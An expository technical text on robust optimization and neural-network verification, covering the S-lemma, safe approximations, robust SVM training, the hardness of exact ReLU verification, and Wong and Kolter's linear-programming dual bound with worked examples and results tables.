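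Without concavity, the two values can differ even in one dimension. Beck and Ben-Tal's counterexample is a least-squares problem in which a number x is chosen to minimize |ax + 2|, where a lies between 1 and 3. The worst error over a is |2x + 2| + |x|, which is smallest at x = −1, so the robust optimum is 1. But if a is known before x is chosen, x = −2/a makes the error zero. The ordinary dual therefore has value 0 for every a, so its maximum over a is also 0. The two values differ because |ax + 2| is convex in a, not concave.

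### The S-lemma

Concavity is sufficient for an exact finite form, but it is not necessary. The best-known exception concerns quadratic functions. Let f and g be quadratic, with no assumption of convexity, and suppose that g is negative at some point. The **S-lemma**, as Pólik and Terlaky (2007), in *A Survey of the S-Lemma*, state it, makes these two conditions equivalent:

- f(ζ) ≥ 0 at every ζ with g(ζ) ≤ 0;
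- there is a number λ ≥ 0 with f(ζ) + λg(ζ) ≥ 0 for every ζ.

The second condition implies the first by weak duality. Yakubovich proved the converse in 1971, decades after control engineers began using the method.

To apply it, consider the robust constraint

ζᵀPζ + 2pᵀζ + q ≤ 0 for every ζ with ‖ζ‖₂ ≤ ρ,

where P is any symmetric matrix and ρ is positive. Let f be the left side with its sign reversed, and let g(ζ) = ‖ζ‖₂² − ρ². The constraint then holds exactly when some λ ≥ 0 makes

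λ(‖ζ‖₂² − ρ²) − ζᵀPζ − 2pᵀζ − q

nonnegative for every ζ. A quadratic function is nonnegative everywhere exactly when its matrix of coefficients is positive semidefinite. With a semicolon between rows, the condition is

**[ λI − P, −p ; −pᵀ, −q − λρ² ] is positive semidefinite for some λ ≥ 0.**

If P, p and q depend linearly on x, this is a semidefinite constraint in x and λ.

For example, the largest value of 2ζ₁² + 2ζ₂ over the unit ball is 2.5, at the two points (±√3/2, 1/2). The function is not concave, and no affine function lies above it everywhere, so the Fenchel condition gives no bound. The S-lemma adds λ(1 − ζ₁² − ζ₂²), which is nonnegative on the ball. With λ = 2, the sum is the concave function 2 + 2ζ₂ − 2ζ₂², whose maximum is exactly 2.5.

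Ben-Tal and Nemirovski use the S-lemma for convex quadratic constraints ‖Ax‖₂² ≤ 2bᵀx + c in which A, b and c all vary over one ellipsoid. The lemma replaces the requirement that the constraint hold over the whole ellipsoid with the requirement that a single matrix of the form E(x) − F(x)ᵀF(x) be positive semidefinite. This matrix is quadratic in x, but it is positive semidefinite exactly when the larger matrix [E(x), F(x)ᵀ; F(x), I] is, and the larger matrix is linear in x. The robust counterpart is therefore a semidefinite program with one extra variable per constraint. The same lemma later gives an exact form for networks with polynomial activations.

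This exactness comes from a hidden convexity. An extra coordinate turns f and g into homogeneous quadratics, which have no linear or constant terms. Dines proved that the pairs (f(z), g(z)) then form a convex set in the plane as z ranges over all vectors, even when neither function is convex. If no z has f(z) < 0 and g(z) ≤ 0, this set does not meet the quadrant of pairs with those signs. A line therefore separates the set from the quadrant, and its slope gives λ. The requirement that g be negative somewhere rules out a line that gives f no weight.

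Pólik and Terlaky also give a proof with matrices. A homogeneous quadratic in z is linear in the matrix Z = zzᵀ, so one can relax the problem by letting Z be any positive semidefinite matrix. If Z satisfies the relaxed version of g ≤ 0, it splits into a sum of matrices zᵢzᵢᵀ with g(zᵢ) ≤ 0 for each i. If the relaxed f is also negative at Z, f(zᵢ) is negative for at least one i. The relaxation therefore has a solution only if the original system does.

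This argument splits Z so as to respect one inequality, and in general it fails with more than one. Pólik and Terlaky give a simple example. The inequalities u² ≥ 1, v² ≥ 1, u ≥ 0 and v ≥ 0 together imply uv ≥ 1, but no choice of multipliers proves it. A proof by multipliers would subtract nonnegative multiples of u² − 1, v² − 1, u and v from uv − 1 and leave a function that is never negative. The quadratic part of that function is uv − λ₁u² − λ₂v², which is negative at u = 1, v = −1 for any nonnegative multipliers. Scaling that point up makes the quadratic part outweigh the linear and constant terms, so the whole function becomes negative.

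### From a ball to a polytope

A box in n dimensions needs n quadratic inequalities, ζᵢ² ≤ 1, so the S-lemma does not cover it. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski show that the difficulty is real and not a defect of the method. They take the constraint

a₁²x₁² + … + aₙ²xₙ² ≤ 1

and let a range over a parallelotope centred at the origin, that is, a box after an invertible linear map. At x = (1, …, 1), the constraint holds for all the data exactly when the parallelotope lies inside the unit ball. Deciding this is NP-hard: an efficient general method for it would also solve a large class of problems for which nobody has found one. Even checking a single given decision is therefore hard, before any optimization over x begins.

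The uncertainty set here is a convex polytope, and the constraint is convex in x and also convex in a. The inner problem therefore maximizes a convex function over a, which can have a separate local maximum at each of many corners. Whether the worst case is tractable depends on the constraint and the uncertainty set together, not just on the set being convex.

| Constraint, as a function of the data | One ball or ellipsoid | General polytope |
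|---|---|---|
| Linear | exact, second-order cone | exact, linear |
| Concave | exact, convex | exact, convex |
| Quadratic, not concave | exact, semidefinite | NP-hard in general |
| Matrix inequality, linear in the data | NP-hard in general | NP-hard in general |

For matrix inequalities, even an ellipsoid is too complicated in general.

A nonlinear constraint keeps an exact finite form if it is a sum of convex functions of one uncertain number each and the uncertainty set is a box with sides parallel to the axes. Each number can then take its worse endpoint separately, so the constraint needs two inequalities per coordinate instead of one for each of the 2ⁿ corners. Ben-Tal and colleagues use this for errors in carrying out a decision. They also treat constraints that are linear in b = (f₁(a₁), …, fₙ(aₙ)), where each aᵢ has its own interval. Because of this linearity, replacing each curve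 bᵢ = fᵢ(aᵢ) by its convex hull doesn't change the worst case. For a convex fᵢ, the hull is the region between the curve and the chord joining its ends, which is a triangle for a ReLU whose input can be negative or positive.

### Safe approximations

When the exact robust counterpart is intractable, the usual substitute is a **safe approximation**, a tractable constraint that only robust decisions can satisfy. It may also reject some robust decisions. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski, in *Selected Topics in Robust Convex Optimization*, measure this conservatism with a tightness factor ϑ ≥ 1. If the approximation rejects a decision x for perturbations of size ρ, then x violates the original constraint for some perturbation of size ϑρ.

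For a quadratic function ζᵀQζ over the box |ζᵢ| ≤ 1, one can use the S-lemma's method with a separate multiplier for each inequality. If the diagonal matrix with entries λᵢ ≥ 0 minus Q is positive semidefinite, then

ζᵀQζ ≤ λ₁ζ₁² + … + λₙζₙ² ≤ λ₁ + … + λₙ.

Finding the best multipliers is a semidefinite program. For example, take

(ζ₁ − ζ₂)² + (ζ₁ − ζ₃)² + (ζ₂ − ζ₃)² = 3(ζ₁² + ζ₂² + ζ₃²) − (ζ₁ + ζ₂ + ζ₃)².

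At a corner of the box, at most two of the three pairs can differ, so the true maximum is 8. The best multipliers all equal 3 and give an upper bound of 9, so this approximation would reject a robust constraint with a limit of 8.5 even though the constraint holds.

Nesterov proved that, for positive definite Q, this bound is never more than π/2 ≈ 1.57 times the true maximum, however many variables there are. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2002), in *On Tractable Approximations of Uncertain Linear Matrix Inequalities Affected by Interval Uncertainty*, recover his result from a more general theorem about the **matrix cube problem**. This asks whether

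B₀ + u₁B₁ + … + u_L B_L is positive semidefinite whenever every |uᵢ| ≤ ρ,

where the Bᵢ are given symmetric matrices. The problem is NP-hard even if B₁, …, B_L have rank at most 2. The safe approximation looks for symmetric matrices X₁, …, X_L such that

Xᵢ − ρBᵢ, Xᵢ + ρBᵢ and B₀ − (X₁ + … + X_L) are all positive semidefinite.

Each Xᵢ bounds the effect of its own perturbation in either direction, and B₀ must be large enough to offset all these bounds together. If such matrices exist, the answer to the matrix cube problem is yes.

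The matrix cube theorem bounds the error when no such matrices exist. If μ is the largest rank among B₁, …, B_L, then some perturbation of size ϑ(μ)ρ makes the matrix fail to be positive semidefinite. The factor ϑ(μ) is 1 for rank 1, so the approximation is exact in that case. It is π/2 for rank 2, about 1.73 for rank 3 and 2 for rank 4, and it never exceeds π√μ/2. It does not depend on the number of perturbations or, for a given rank, on the size of the matrices. The proof takes the dual of the infeasible semidefinite program and uses a random Gaussian vector to show that a harmful perturbation exists. *Dilation theory* (2020) describes later work that gives sharp estimates of the error.

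Low ranks are common in control engineering, where changing one entry of a system's matrix typically changes the stability condition by a matrix of rank at most 2. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski consider linear systems whose matrix entries are known only to within intervals, and ask how wide the intervals can be while a single quadratic function still proves every such system stable. Their approximation gives a safe width, and the true limit is at most π/2 times that width.

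For uncertainty sets between a ball and a general polytope, the approximation guarantee weakens slowly. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski treat constraints that limit the Euclidean length of an uncertain vector, where the vector's data vary independently of the limit's data. Their approximation is exact when the set for the vector's data is a single ellipsoid, and the approximation factor is π/2 when it is a box. For an intersection of ellipsoids with the same centre, the factor is √(2 ln(6r)), where r is the sum of the ranks of the matrices that define the ellipsoids. This is about 3.6 for r = 100 and 4.7 for r = 10,000.

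## Why is a linear classifier solvable exactly and a ReLU network not?

For a classifier, the uncertain data is the perturbation δ that an adversary adds to the input x. A linear classifier's margin is linear in δ, so the linear theory applies directly. Even one hidden layer of ReLUs makes the adversary's problem the hard kind from the previous section, maximizing a convex function over a polytope.

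### The worst-case margin of a linear classifier

A linear classifier gives class k the score wₖᵀx + bₖ. Its margin against a rival is the difference of two such scores, so it has the form wᵀx + b, where w is the correct class's weight vector minus the rival's. Over the ℓ∞ ball of radius ε, the smallest margin is

min { wᵀ(x + δ) + b : ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε } = **wᵀx + b − ε‖w‖₁**.

This is the earlier formula for a box, applied to a margin. The perturbation δᵢ = −ε sign(wᵢ) attains the minimum, so the margin under this attack equals both the true worst case and the best dual bound. The classifier is safe against this rival class exactly when the clean margin (at δ = 0) exceeds ε‖w‖₁.

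Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced a fast attack that moves every input coordinate by ε in the direction of the sign of the loss gradient. They point out that for logistic regression, a linear classifier, this is the most damaging perturbation that changes each coordinate by at most ε. Their logistic regression model had an error rate of 1.6% at distinguishing handwritten 3s from 7s in the MNIST dataset, which rose to 99% under the attack with ε = 0.25 on pixel values between 0 and 1.

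Much of the attack's effect comes from the dimension of the input. If the weights have average absolute value m, an attack that changes each pixel by ε lowers the margin by εm per pixel on average, or 784εm for a 28 × 28 image. If all the weights have that size, adding ε or −ε to each pixel at random typically changes the margin by only about √784 × εm, or 28εm.

### Robust training as a convex problem

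Support vector machines (SVMs) train a linear classifier with the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − margin). For two classes with labels yᵢ = ±1, the margin on example i is yᵢ(wᵀxᵢ + b). The hinge loss never rises as the margin grows, so the perturbation that minimizes the margin also maximizes the loss. Substituting the worst-case margin gives the robust training problem

minimize over w and b: Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢ(wᵀxᵢ + b) + ε‖w‖₁).

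This is convex in w and b, and adding variables uⱼ ≥ |wⱼ| turns it into a linear program. The same substitution works for any convex loss that never increases with the margin. *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training* (2024) applies it to the logistic loss and solves the resulting smooth constrained problem.

The term ε‖w‖₁ resembles ℓ1 regularization, which adds a multiple of ‖w‖₁ to the total loss to keep the weights small. But ε‖w‖₁ is inside each example's loss, and it has no effect on an example whose margin is at least 1 + ε‖w‖₁. Goodfellow and colleagues found that this difference matters in practice. Their MNIST networks trained well on attacks with ε = 0.25, whereas an ℓ1 penalty on the first layer with a coefficient of only 0.0025 left the training error above 5%.

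Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, found the uncertainty set for which robustness and regularization are the same. Instead of allowing every example its own perturbation of size ε, they let all the examples share one budget:

‖δ₁‖∞ + … + ‖δₘ‖∞ ≤ c.

If no linear classifier separates the training data, the worst total hinge loss over this set equals

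c‖w‖₁ + Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢ(wᵀxᵢ + b)),

which is the ordinary regularized SVM objective. Their theorem covers any norm, with the dual norm as the penalty.

The proof bounds the worst loss from both sides. A perturbation δᵢ raises the loss on example i by at most ‖δᵢ‖∞‖w‖₁, so the total rises by at most c‖w‖₁. Because the data are not separable, every classifier misclassifies at least one example. The loss on that example is already positive, so using the whole budget on it raises the loss by exactly c‖w‖₁. On separable data the increase can be less than c‖w‖₁, and the regularized objective is then only an upper bound.

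Suppose three examples have clean margins 3, 1.2 and −0.5, and ε‖w‖₁ = 0.5. The clean hinge losses are 0, 0 and 1.5. If the adversary can move each example by ε, the losses become 0, 0.3 and 2, for a total of 2.3. If the adversary instead has a shared budget of 3ε, it does the most damage by using it all on the third example, which brings the total to 3. The first example's large margin keeps its loss at zero when each example is perturbed separately, but does not reduce the regularization penalty.

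Xu and colleagues regard separate perturbations as the more conservative model because the sets they compare differ in size. If each of the m examples may move by the full c, the total disturbance can reach mc. They use the equivalence to explain why regularized classifiers tend to be robust to noise, but it does not make ordinary regularization a defence against an adversary who can change every input by ε.

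For separable data, the most robust classifier is the one with the smallest ‖w‖₁ when w and b are scaled so that the smallest margin is 1. Every training example withstands perturbations of size ε as long as ε‖w‖₁ is at most the smallest margin, so with this scaling the largest such ε is 1/‖w‖₁. *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* (2021) gives this result for general norms.

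### What changes with a hidden layer

The hinge loss is a ReLU applied to a linear function of δ, so it is convex in δ. Maximizing a convex function is hard in general, but a single ReLU is largest when its input is largest, so the worst case is easy to find. With several ReLUs, the perturbation that maximizes one input may not maximize the others.

Consider a network with one hidden layer, whose loss is Σⱼ aⱼ ReLU(wⱼᵀx + bⱼ) plus a constant. If every aⱼ is negative, the loss is concave in x and a linear program finds its exact maximum. A neuron with a positive aⱼ contributes a convex term, which has a bend within the ball if the neuron is unstable (can be on or off there). The loss is then generally not concave, so the proof of strong duality does not apply and only weak duality is guaranteed.

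The two-neuron example from the first section is a minimal case. The adversary maximizes

ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), with x₁ and x₂ between −ε and ε.

The true maximum is 2ε, while interval arithmetic, which bounds each neuron separately, gives 4ε. The bounds of −2ε and 2ε on each neuron's input are exact. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) notes that interval arithmetic is always optimal for the first layer, because the input coordinates vary independently. The error comes from adding the two neurons' maximum outputs of 2ε, which cannot occur together because the first requires x₂ = ε and the second requires x₂ = −ε.

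Duality can take account of the shared inputs. Write z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂, and give these equations multipliers λ₁ and λ₂. For any multipliers, the maximum is at most

max over x of [λ₁(x₁ + x₂) + λ₂(x₁ − x₂)] + max over z₁ of [ReLU(z₁) − λ₁z₁] + max over z₂ of [ReLU(z₂) − λ₂z₂],

with each zᵢ between −2ε and 2ε. Setting both multipliers to zero gives the interval value of 4ε. Better multipliers lower the bound but cannot bring it down to 2ε. At the true optimum (ε, ε), the second neuron's input is 0. But ReLU(z₂) − λ₂z₂ is convex, with a bend at 0, and for every λ₂ it is larger at one end of the interval than at 0. The best multipliers give 3ε, which is also the linear programming value, and a semidefinite relaxation gives about 2.41ε.

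### How hard the exact answer is

A ReLU network is affine wherever no neuron switches, so checking every on/off combination would give the exact maximum, but n neurons have up to 2ⁿ combinations. No method is known that avoids exponential growth for every network, and there is strong evidence that none exists. Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, gives a short illustration. For a graph, take one input xᵢ between 0 and 1 for each vertex, and add up

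ReLU(xᵢ − xⱼ) + ReLU(xⱼ − xᵢ) = |xᵢ − xⱼ|

over the edges. The sum is convex, so it reaches its maximum at a corner of the box, where every xᵢ is 0 or 1. There it counts the edges between the 0s and the 1s. Maximizing this one-layer network therefore solves MAX-CUT, the NP-hard problem of dividing a graph's vertices into two groups with as many edges as possible between them. For a triangle the true maximum is 2, while interval arithmetic allows each of the six ReLUs an output of 1 and gives 6.

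The standard hardness result is in *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017). It concerns the problem of deciding whether some input that satisfies given linear constraints makes a ReLU network produce an output that satisfies others. *Reluplex* states that this problem is NP-complete, meaning that it is NP-hard and that a "yes" answer can be checked efficiently given the right evidence. The proof starts from 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of clauses, each requiring at least one of three conditions. If q₁, q₂ and q₃ represent a clause's conditions, with 1 for true and 0 for false, then 1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃) is 1 if the clause holds and 0 if it doesn't. Adding these expressions for all the clauses gives the number satisfied.

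The remaining difficulty is to exclude inputs strictly between 0 and 1. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, showed that the component Katz and colleagues built for this purpose accepts every input from 0 to 1. They repaired it with ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½), which equals |x − ½| and, on that interval, reaches ½ only at 0 and 1. They also filled a gap in the argument that a harmful input always has a description short enough to serve as evidence, and proved that NP-hardness already holds with one hidden layer and one output.

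Certifying a network means proving that every allowed input is safe, the opposite of finding a harmful one. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) notes that deciding whether every allowed input is safe is coNP-complete, the counterpart of NP-completeness for "no" answers. One harmful input is enough to show that a network is unsafe, but safe networks may have no comparably short proof. If a linear program that gave the exact worst loss could be constructed in polynomial time for every ReLU network, then P would equal NP, and 3-SAT and MAX-CUT would have efficient algorithms.

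Approximating the answer is also hard in general. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) prove in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* that it is NP-hard to approximate a ReLU network's maximum within any multiplicative factor. Unless P = NP, then, no efficient method can bound the maximum of every ReLU network with a guarantee like Nesterov's factor of π/2 for quadratics over a box. The smallest ℓ1 perturbation that changes a prediction is also hard to approximate. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) shows that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate its size within a factor of about ln n in a network with n neurons.

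### What hardness means for a particular network

These theorems rule out an efficient method that works for every network, but a given network may still be easy to verify. Sälzer and Lange show that the problem takes polynomial time when the number of ReLUs is bounded. A low input dimension also helps. A network with two inputs and one hidden layer of 100 neurons divides the plane into at most 5,051 regions, far fewer than 2¹⁰⁰. For a fixed input dimension and depth, checking every region takes polynomial time, though the exponent grows with both. Froese and colleagues show that this is essentially the best possible under a standard complexity assumption.

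Trained networks can be much easier to verify than the worst case. Katz and colleagues proved several properties of networks for an aircraft collision avoidance system. Each network had 300 ReLUs, but their solver could ignore many of them during its search. Tjeng and colleagues used mixed-integer programming, with a binary variable for each unstable neuron. For one MNIST classifier and ε = 0.1, they found a harmful perturbation for 4.38% of the test images and a certificate for the rest. On a convolutional network trained with a linear programming dual bound, their method took an average of 3.5 seconds per image, almost all of it spent computing pre-activation bounds. They explain that most neurons can be proved stable and so need no binary variable.

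Soltanalian adds independent random noise to every weight and bias of a worst-case network and proves, under a standard assumption, that no exact verifier runs in expected polynomial time on all such networks. The absence of exact coincidences among trained weights therefore cannot alone explain why some trained networks are easy to verify. He does not claim that typical trained networks are hard. Training for robustness can make networks easier to verify, but *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* (2018) reports that training on adversarial examples alone is not enough for efficient exact verification.

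Exact verifiers still run under time limits. In the annual competition described in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), a correct answer earns 10 points, a wrong one loses 150, and a timeout earns nothing. A timeout leaves the question open, however much the verifier has already searched.

### Attacks from below, relaxations from above

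Gradient attacks need much less computation than exact verification, but the loss they find is only a lower bound on the true maximum. More steps or better starting points can bring it closer.

In the two-neuron example, the gradient is zero wherever both neurons are off, which is a quarter of the square. Ten independent random starts all land there about once in a million tries. From anywhere else in the square, following the gradient leads to 2ε. Larger networks can also have local maxima that stop an attack too early. In the MAX-CUT network for four vertices joined in a ring, the output at (0, 0, 1, 1) is 2 and no small change increases it, but the output at (0, 1, 0, 1) is 4. Tjeng and colleagues found this kind of failure in practice. Across the MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks they examined, their exact method found more harmful perturbations than a strong gradient attack did.

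The same weakness affects training. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) trains networks on the perturbations that a gradient attack finds. It justifies this with Danskin's theorem, under which the gradient of the loss at a worst-case perturbation is also a gradient of the worst-case loss. But the tutorial *From adversarial examples to training robust models* notes that the theorem strictly applies only when the attack finds the true maximum. Training on attacks often produces networks that resist them, but the measured loss is still only a lower bound on the worst-case loss.

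Both the adversary's problem and the training problem are tractable for a linear classifier because its score is linear in the perturbation when the weights are fixed, and linear in the weights when the input is fixed. A ReLU network has neither property, and duality offers a different remedy for each. The first is to relax the adversary's problem and accept an upper bound on the loss. *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope* (2017) does this with a linear programming dual that takes about as much computation as a few passes through the network, so training can minimize the bound directly. The second is to make the training problem convex, which is possible for two-layer ReLU networks by changing the variables to represent neurons grouped by activation pattern.

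## How does a linear programming dual bound a network's loss?

In *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope*, Eric Wong and Zico Kolter bound a ReLU network's worst loss. They replace each ReLU with a small convex set, which turns the adversary's problem into a linear program, and then take the dual of that program. They show that one backward pass through the network produces a feasible dual point, so they don't need to run a linear programming solver.

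### The triangle relaxation

Consider one ReLU unit with input z and output h, and suppose that z stays between l and u for every allowed perturbation. If u ≤ 0, the unit is always off and h = 0. If l ≥ 0, it is always on and h = z. Both relations are linear and need no relaxation. If l < 0 < u, the neuron is unstable, and the **triangle relaxation** is the smallest convex set that contains the graph of its ReLU:

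h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

The last inequality keeps h below the chord from (l, 0) to (u, u). The relaxation is loosest at z = 0, where the ReLU outputs 0 but the triangle allows any h up to u|l|/(u − l). In the two-neuron example, l = −2ε and u = 2ε, so this upper limit is ε. Wong and Kolter note that Ehlers had used the same triangle in 2017 as one step of an exact verifier.

### The dual as a network run backwards

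Number the hidden layers from 1 to K. Let zᵢ = Wᵢhᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ be the inputs to the ReLUs of layer i and hᵢ their outputs, with h₀ the perturbed input. The loss is cᵀh_K + d, where c is the rival's output weights minus those of the correct class, and d is the same difference of biases. Relaxing every unstable neuron gives a linear program over all the activations:

maximize cᵀh_K + d

subject to ‖h₀ − x‖∞ ≤ ε, zᵢ = Wᵢhᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ, and each pair (z, h) in its triangle.

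For stable neurons, the constraint h = z or h = 0 replaces the triangle. Wong and Kolter considered it impractical to solve this program for every training example and rival class. But by weak duality, any feasible dual point gives a valid bound.

To find one, look at a single unstable neuron. Let p be the weight that the later layers place on its output h, and q the multiplier on the equation that defines its input z. The triangle has three edges, so it needs three nonnegative multipliers: s for the chord, written as (u − l)h − uz ≤ −ul, t₀ for h ≥ 0 and t₁ for h ≥ z. The dual constraints are

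(u − l)s − t₀ − t₁ = p and us − t₁ = q,

and the neuron adds su|l| to the bound. If p is positive, take s = p/(u − l) and set the other two to zero, which gives q = pu/(u − l). If p is negative, set s to zero and split |p| between t₀ and t₁. Writing α for the share that goes to t₁ gives q = αp. Using all three multipliers at once cannot improve the best bound, as long as l and u are no tighter than the relaxed earlier layers already imply.

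The dual variables therefore follow from a backward pass. It starts with p = c at the last hidden layer and applies one of three rules to each neuron:

- always off: q = 0;
- always on: q = p;
- unstable: q = pu/(u − l) if p ≥ 0, and q = αp if p < 0, for any α between 0 and 1.

Multiplying by the transposed weights, pᵢ₋₁ = Wᵢᵀqᵢ, then gives the weights for the layer before. Ordinary backpropagation does the same, except that every neuron is either on or off. When the pass reaches the input, the bound on the loss is

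**d + Σᵢ bᵢᵀqᵢ + xᵀp₀ + ε‖p₀‖₁ + Σ |l| max(q, 0)**,

where the last sum runs over the unstable neurons. This is Wong and Kolter's Theorem 1 with the signs reversed, since they state it as a lower bound on the margin.

The first three terms sum to the value, at the clean input, of a linear function that replaces the network. The fourth is the most a perturbation can add to that function, the same dual-norm term as for a linear classifier. The fifth accounts for the relaxation. For each unstable neuron with positive weight, it adds p times the height of the triangle at z = 0. If no neuron is unstable, this term is zero and the bound is exact.

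One can also check the bound without linear programming. For every z between l and u, each rule ensures that

p · ReLU(z) ≤ qz + |l| max(q, 0),

where the last term is present only for unstable neurons. Applying this inequality layer by layer replaces the loss with larger and larger expressions until only a linear function of the input remains.

### Two neurons by hand

In the two-neuron example the rival's score is ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), the clean input is 0 and there are no biases. Both neurons have weight p = 1, and the slope u/(u − l) is 1/2, so q = (1/2, 1/2). Multiplying by the transposed weights gives

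p₀ = (1/2 + 1/2, 1/2 − 1/2) = (1, 0).

The contributions of x₂ cancel, which interval arithmetic does not account for. The perturbation term is ε‖(1, 0)‖₁ = ε, and each neuron adds 2ε × 1/2 = ε for its triangle. The bound is 3ε, compared with 4ε from interval arithmetic and a true maximum of 2ε. Since the correct class's score is 3.5ε, from the first section, the loss is at most −0.5ε. This certifies the network's prediction, which the interval bound could not do.

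The linear program's optimum is also 3ε, for example at x = (ε, ε), where the triangle lets the second neuron output ε although its input is 0. The dual step therefore loses nothing here, and the whole gap of ε comes from the triangles.

The dual step is the same one that reduced a robust linear constraint to finitely many constraints. There, every robust decision has multipliers that prove it robust. A safe network may have none, because strong duality holds for the relaxed problem rather than for the network itself. For example, if the correct class scored 2.5ε, the true worst loss would be −0.5ε, but no multipliers could bring the bound below 0.5ε.

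### Choosing the slope

The slope α matters only where an unstable neuron has a negative weight. The line h = αz lies below the ReLU for every α between 0 and 1, so each choice of α gives a valid bound, though some bounds are much looser than others.

Suppose the two neurons support the correct class instead, so that the loss is −ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂), whose true maximum is 0. With slopes α₁ and α₂, the backward pass gives p₀ = (−α₁ − α₂, α₂ − α₁), and the bound is 2ε times the larger slope. Setting both slopes to zero makes the bound equal the true maximum.

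Wong and Kolter fix α = u/(u − l) instead of searching for the best slopes. This choice makes the lower line parallel to the chord and gives a bound of ε in this example. Its advantage is that q is the same multiple of p whatever the sign of p, so the backward pass becomes a product of matrices.

### Pre-activation bounds from the same dual

The triangles require l and u for every neuron, and the same procedure computes them. The input to a neuron in layer i is the output of a shorter network, so a backward pass starting there bounds it. This pass uses only the intervals of earlier layers, so the bounds can be computed layer by layer from the first. For a first-layer neuron with weights w and bias b, it gives the exact limits wᵀx + b ± ε‖w‖₁. In later layers, fixing the slopes saves work because the passes for the lower and upper bounds then differ only in sign.

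Errors accumulate from layer to layer. If a neuron in a second layer receives h₁ + h₂ − 2.5ε from the two-neuron example, its true input never exceeds −0.5ε, so the neuron is always off. The dual gives an upper limit of 0.5ε, compared with 1.5ε from interval arithmetic, so the neuron still counts as unstable in the next layer's bound.

The difference is much larger in deeper networks. Wong and Kolter report a case from a random network with two inputs, four hidden layers of 100 neurons and two outputs, where the first output ranges from 1.81 to 1.85. The linear programming relaxation stayed close to this range, but bounding each layer separately gave a range of −11.68 to 13.47.

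Their method requires a lot of computation because it sends a vector through the network for each input coordinate and another for each unstable neuron. They say this step scales worse than any other part of the approach and is completely infeasible for images as large as those in ImageNet.

### Other norms

If the uncertainty set is an ℓp ball instead of a box, the dual norm replaces the ℓ1 norm in the term ε‖p₀‖₁ and in the first layer's bounds. The dual norm is the ℓ2 norm for p = 2 and the ℓ∞ norm for p = 1. In the two-neuron example, the true maximum is 2ε over each of the three balls of radius ε. The dual bound is 3ε for the ℓ∞ ball, (1 + √2)ε (about 2.41ε) for the ℓ2 ball, and exactly 2ε for the ℓ1 ball.

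The ℓ2 bound can be very loose in large networks. Chiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) explain in *SDP-CROWN* that the lines for separate neurons hold over a whole box of values, while the coordinates of a point in an ℓ2 ball cannot all be extreme at once. In n dimensions, the corners of the smallest box around the ball are √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface. On a CIFAR-10 network with about 65,000 neurons, they found that an optimized version of this bound certified 2.5% of images against ℓ2 perturbations, compared with 47.5% for multiplying together the limits on how much each layer can stretch distances.

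### From a bound to a training loss

Training usually minimizes the cross-entropy loss, which depends on all the scores. Wong and Kolter bound its worst case using two of its properties. Adding the same number to every score leaves the loss unchanged, so one can subtract the correct class's score from all of them. The loss also rises with each incorrect class's relative score, so replacing these relative scores with their dual upper bounds cannot lower it. The cross-entropy of the vector of bounds is therefore at least as large as the cross-entropy under any allowed perturbation. This step can loosen the bound further, because the perturbation that most raises one incorrect class's relative score may not raise another's.

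Every operation in the bound, including the computation of l and u, is differentiable in the weights almost everywhere, so stochastic gradient descent can minimize the bound directly. This problem is nonconvex because the decision variables are the weights, and the backward pass multiplies the weights of successive layers. A robust linear program, by contrast, is convex, and a solver can choose the decision and the multipliers together. Training may stop at poor weights, but the bound is valid for whatever weights it reaches.

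The method can also flag suspicious inputs at test time. It tries to certify that every input within ε of the given one gets the same predicted class, and flags the input if it can't. Suppose someone changes a correctly classified image by at most ε and the network misclassifies the result. A certificate for the changed image would guarantee that the original gets the same wrong class. Since the original is classified correctly, no such certificate can exist, and the method always flags the changed image. It also flags some harmless images.

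### Wong and Kolter's experiments

Their main test used MNIST with ε = 0.1. The network had two convolutional layers with 16 and 32 channels, a fully connected layer of 100 units and an output layer of 10. After robust training, it misclassified 1.80% of clean test images. A gradient attack raised the error to 4.11%, and the dual bound proved that no attack within the ball could raise it above 5.82%, so the certified accuracy is 94.18%.

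They used the same architecture for Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing pictures, and for SVHN, a dataset of house number photographs. For HAR, a dataset of human activities recorded by smartphone sensors, they used a network with one hidden layer of 500 units.

| Data and ε | Training | Clean error | Error under gradient attack | Proven upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | standard | 1.07% | 81.68% | 100% |
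| MNIST, 0.1 | robust | 1.80% | 4.11% | 5.82% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.1 | standard | 9.36% | 81.85% | 100% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.1 | robust | 21.73% | 31.63% | 34.53% |
| HAR, 0.05 | standard | 4.95% | 63.82% | 81.56% |
| HAR, 0.05 | robust | 7.80% | 21.52% | 21.90% |
| SVHN, 0.01 | standard | 16.01% | 83.43% | 100% |
| SVHN, 0.01 | robust | 20.38% | 33.74% | 40.67% |

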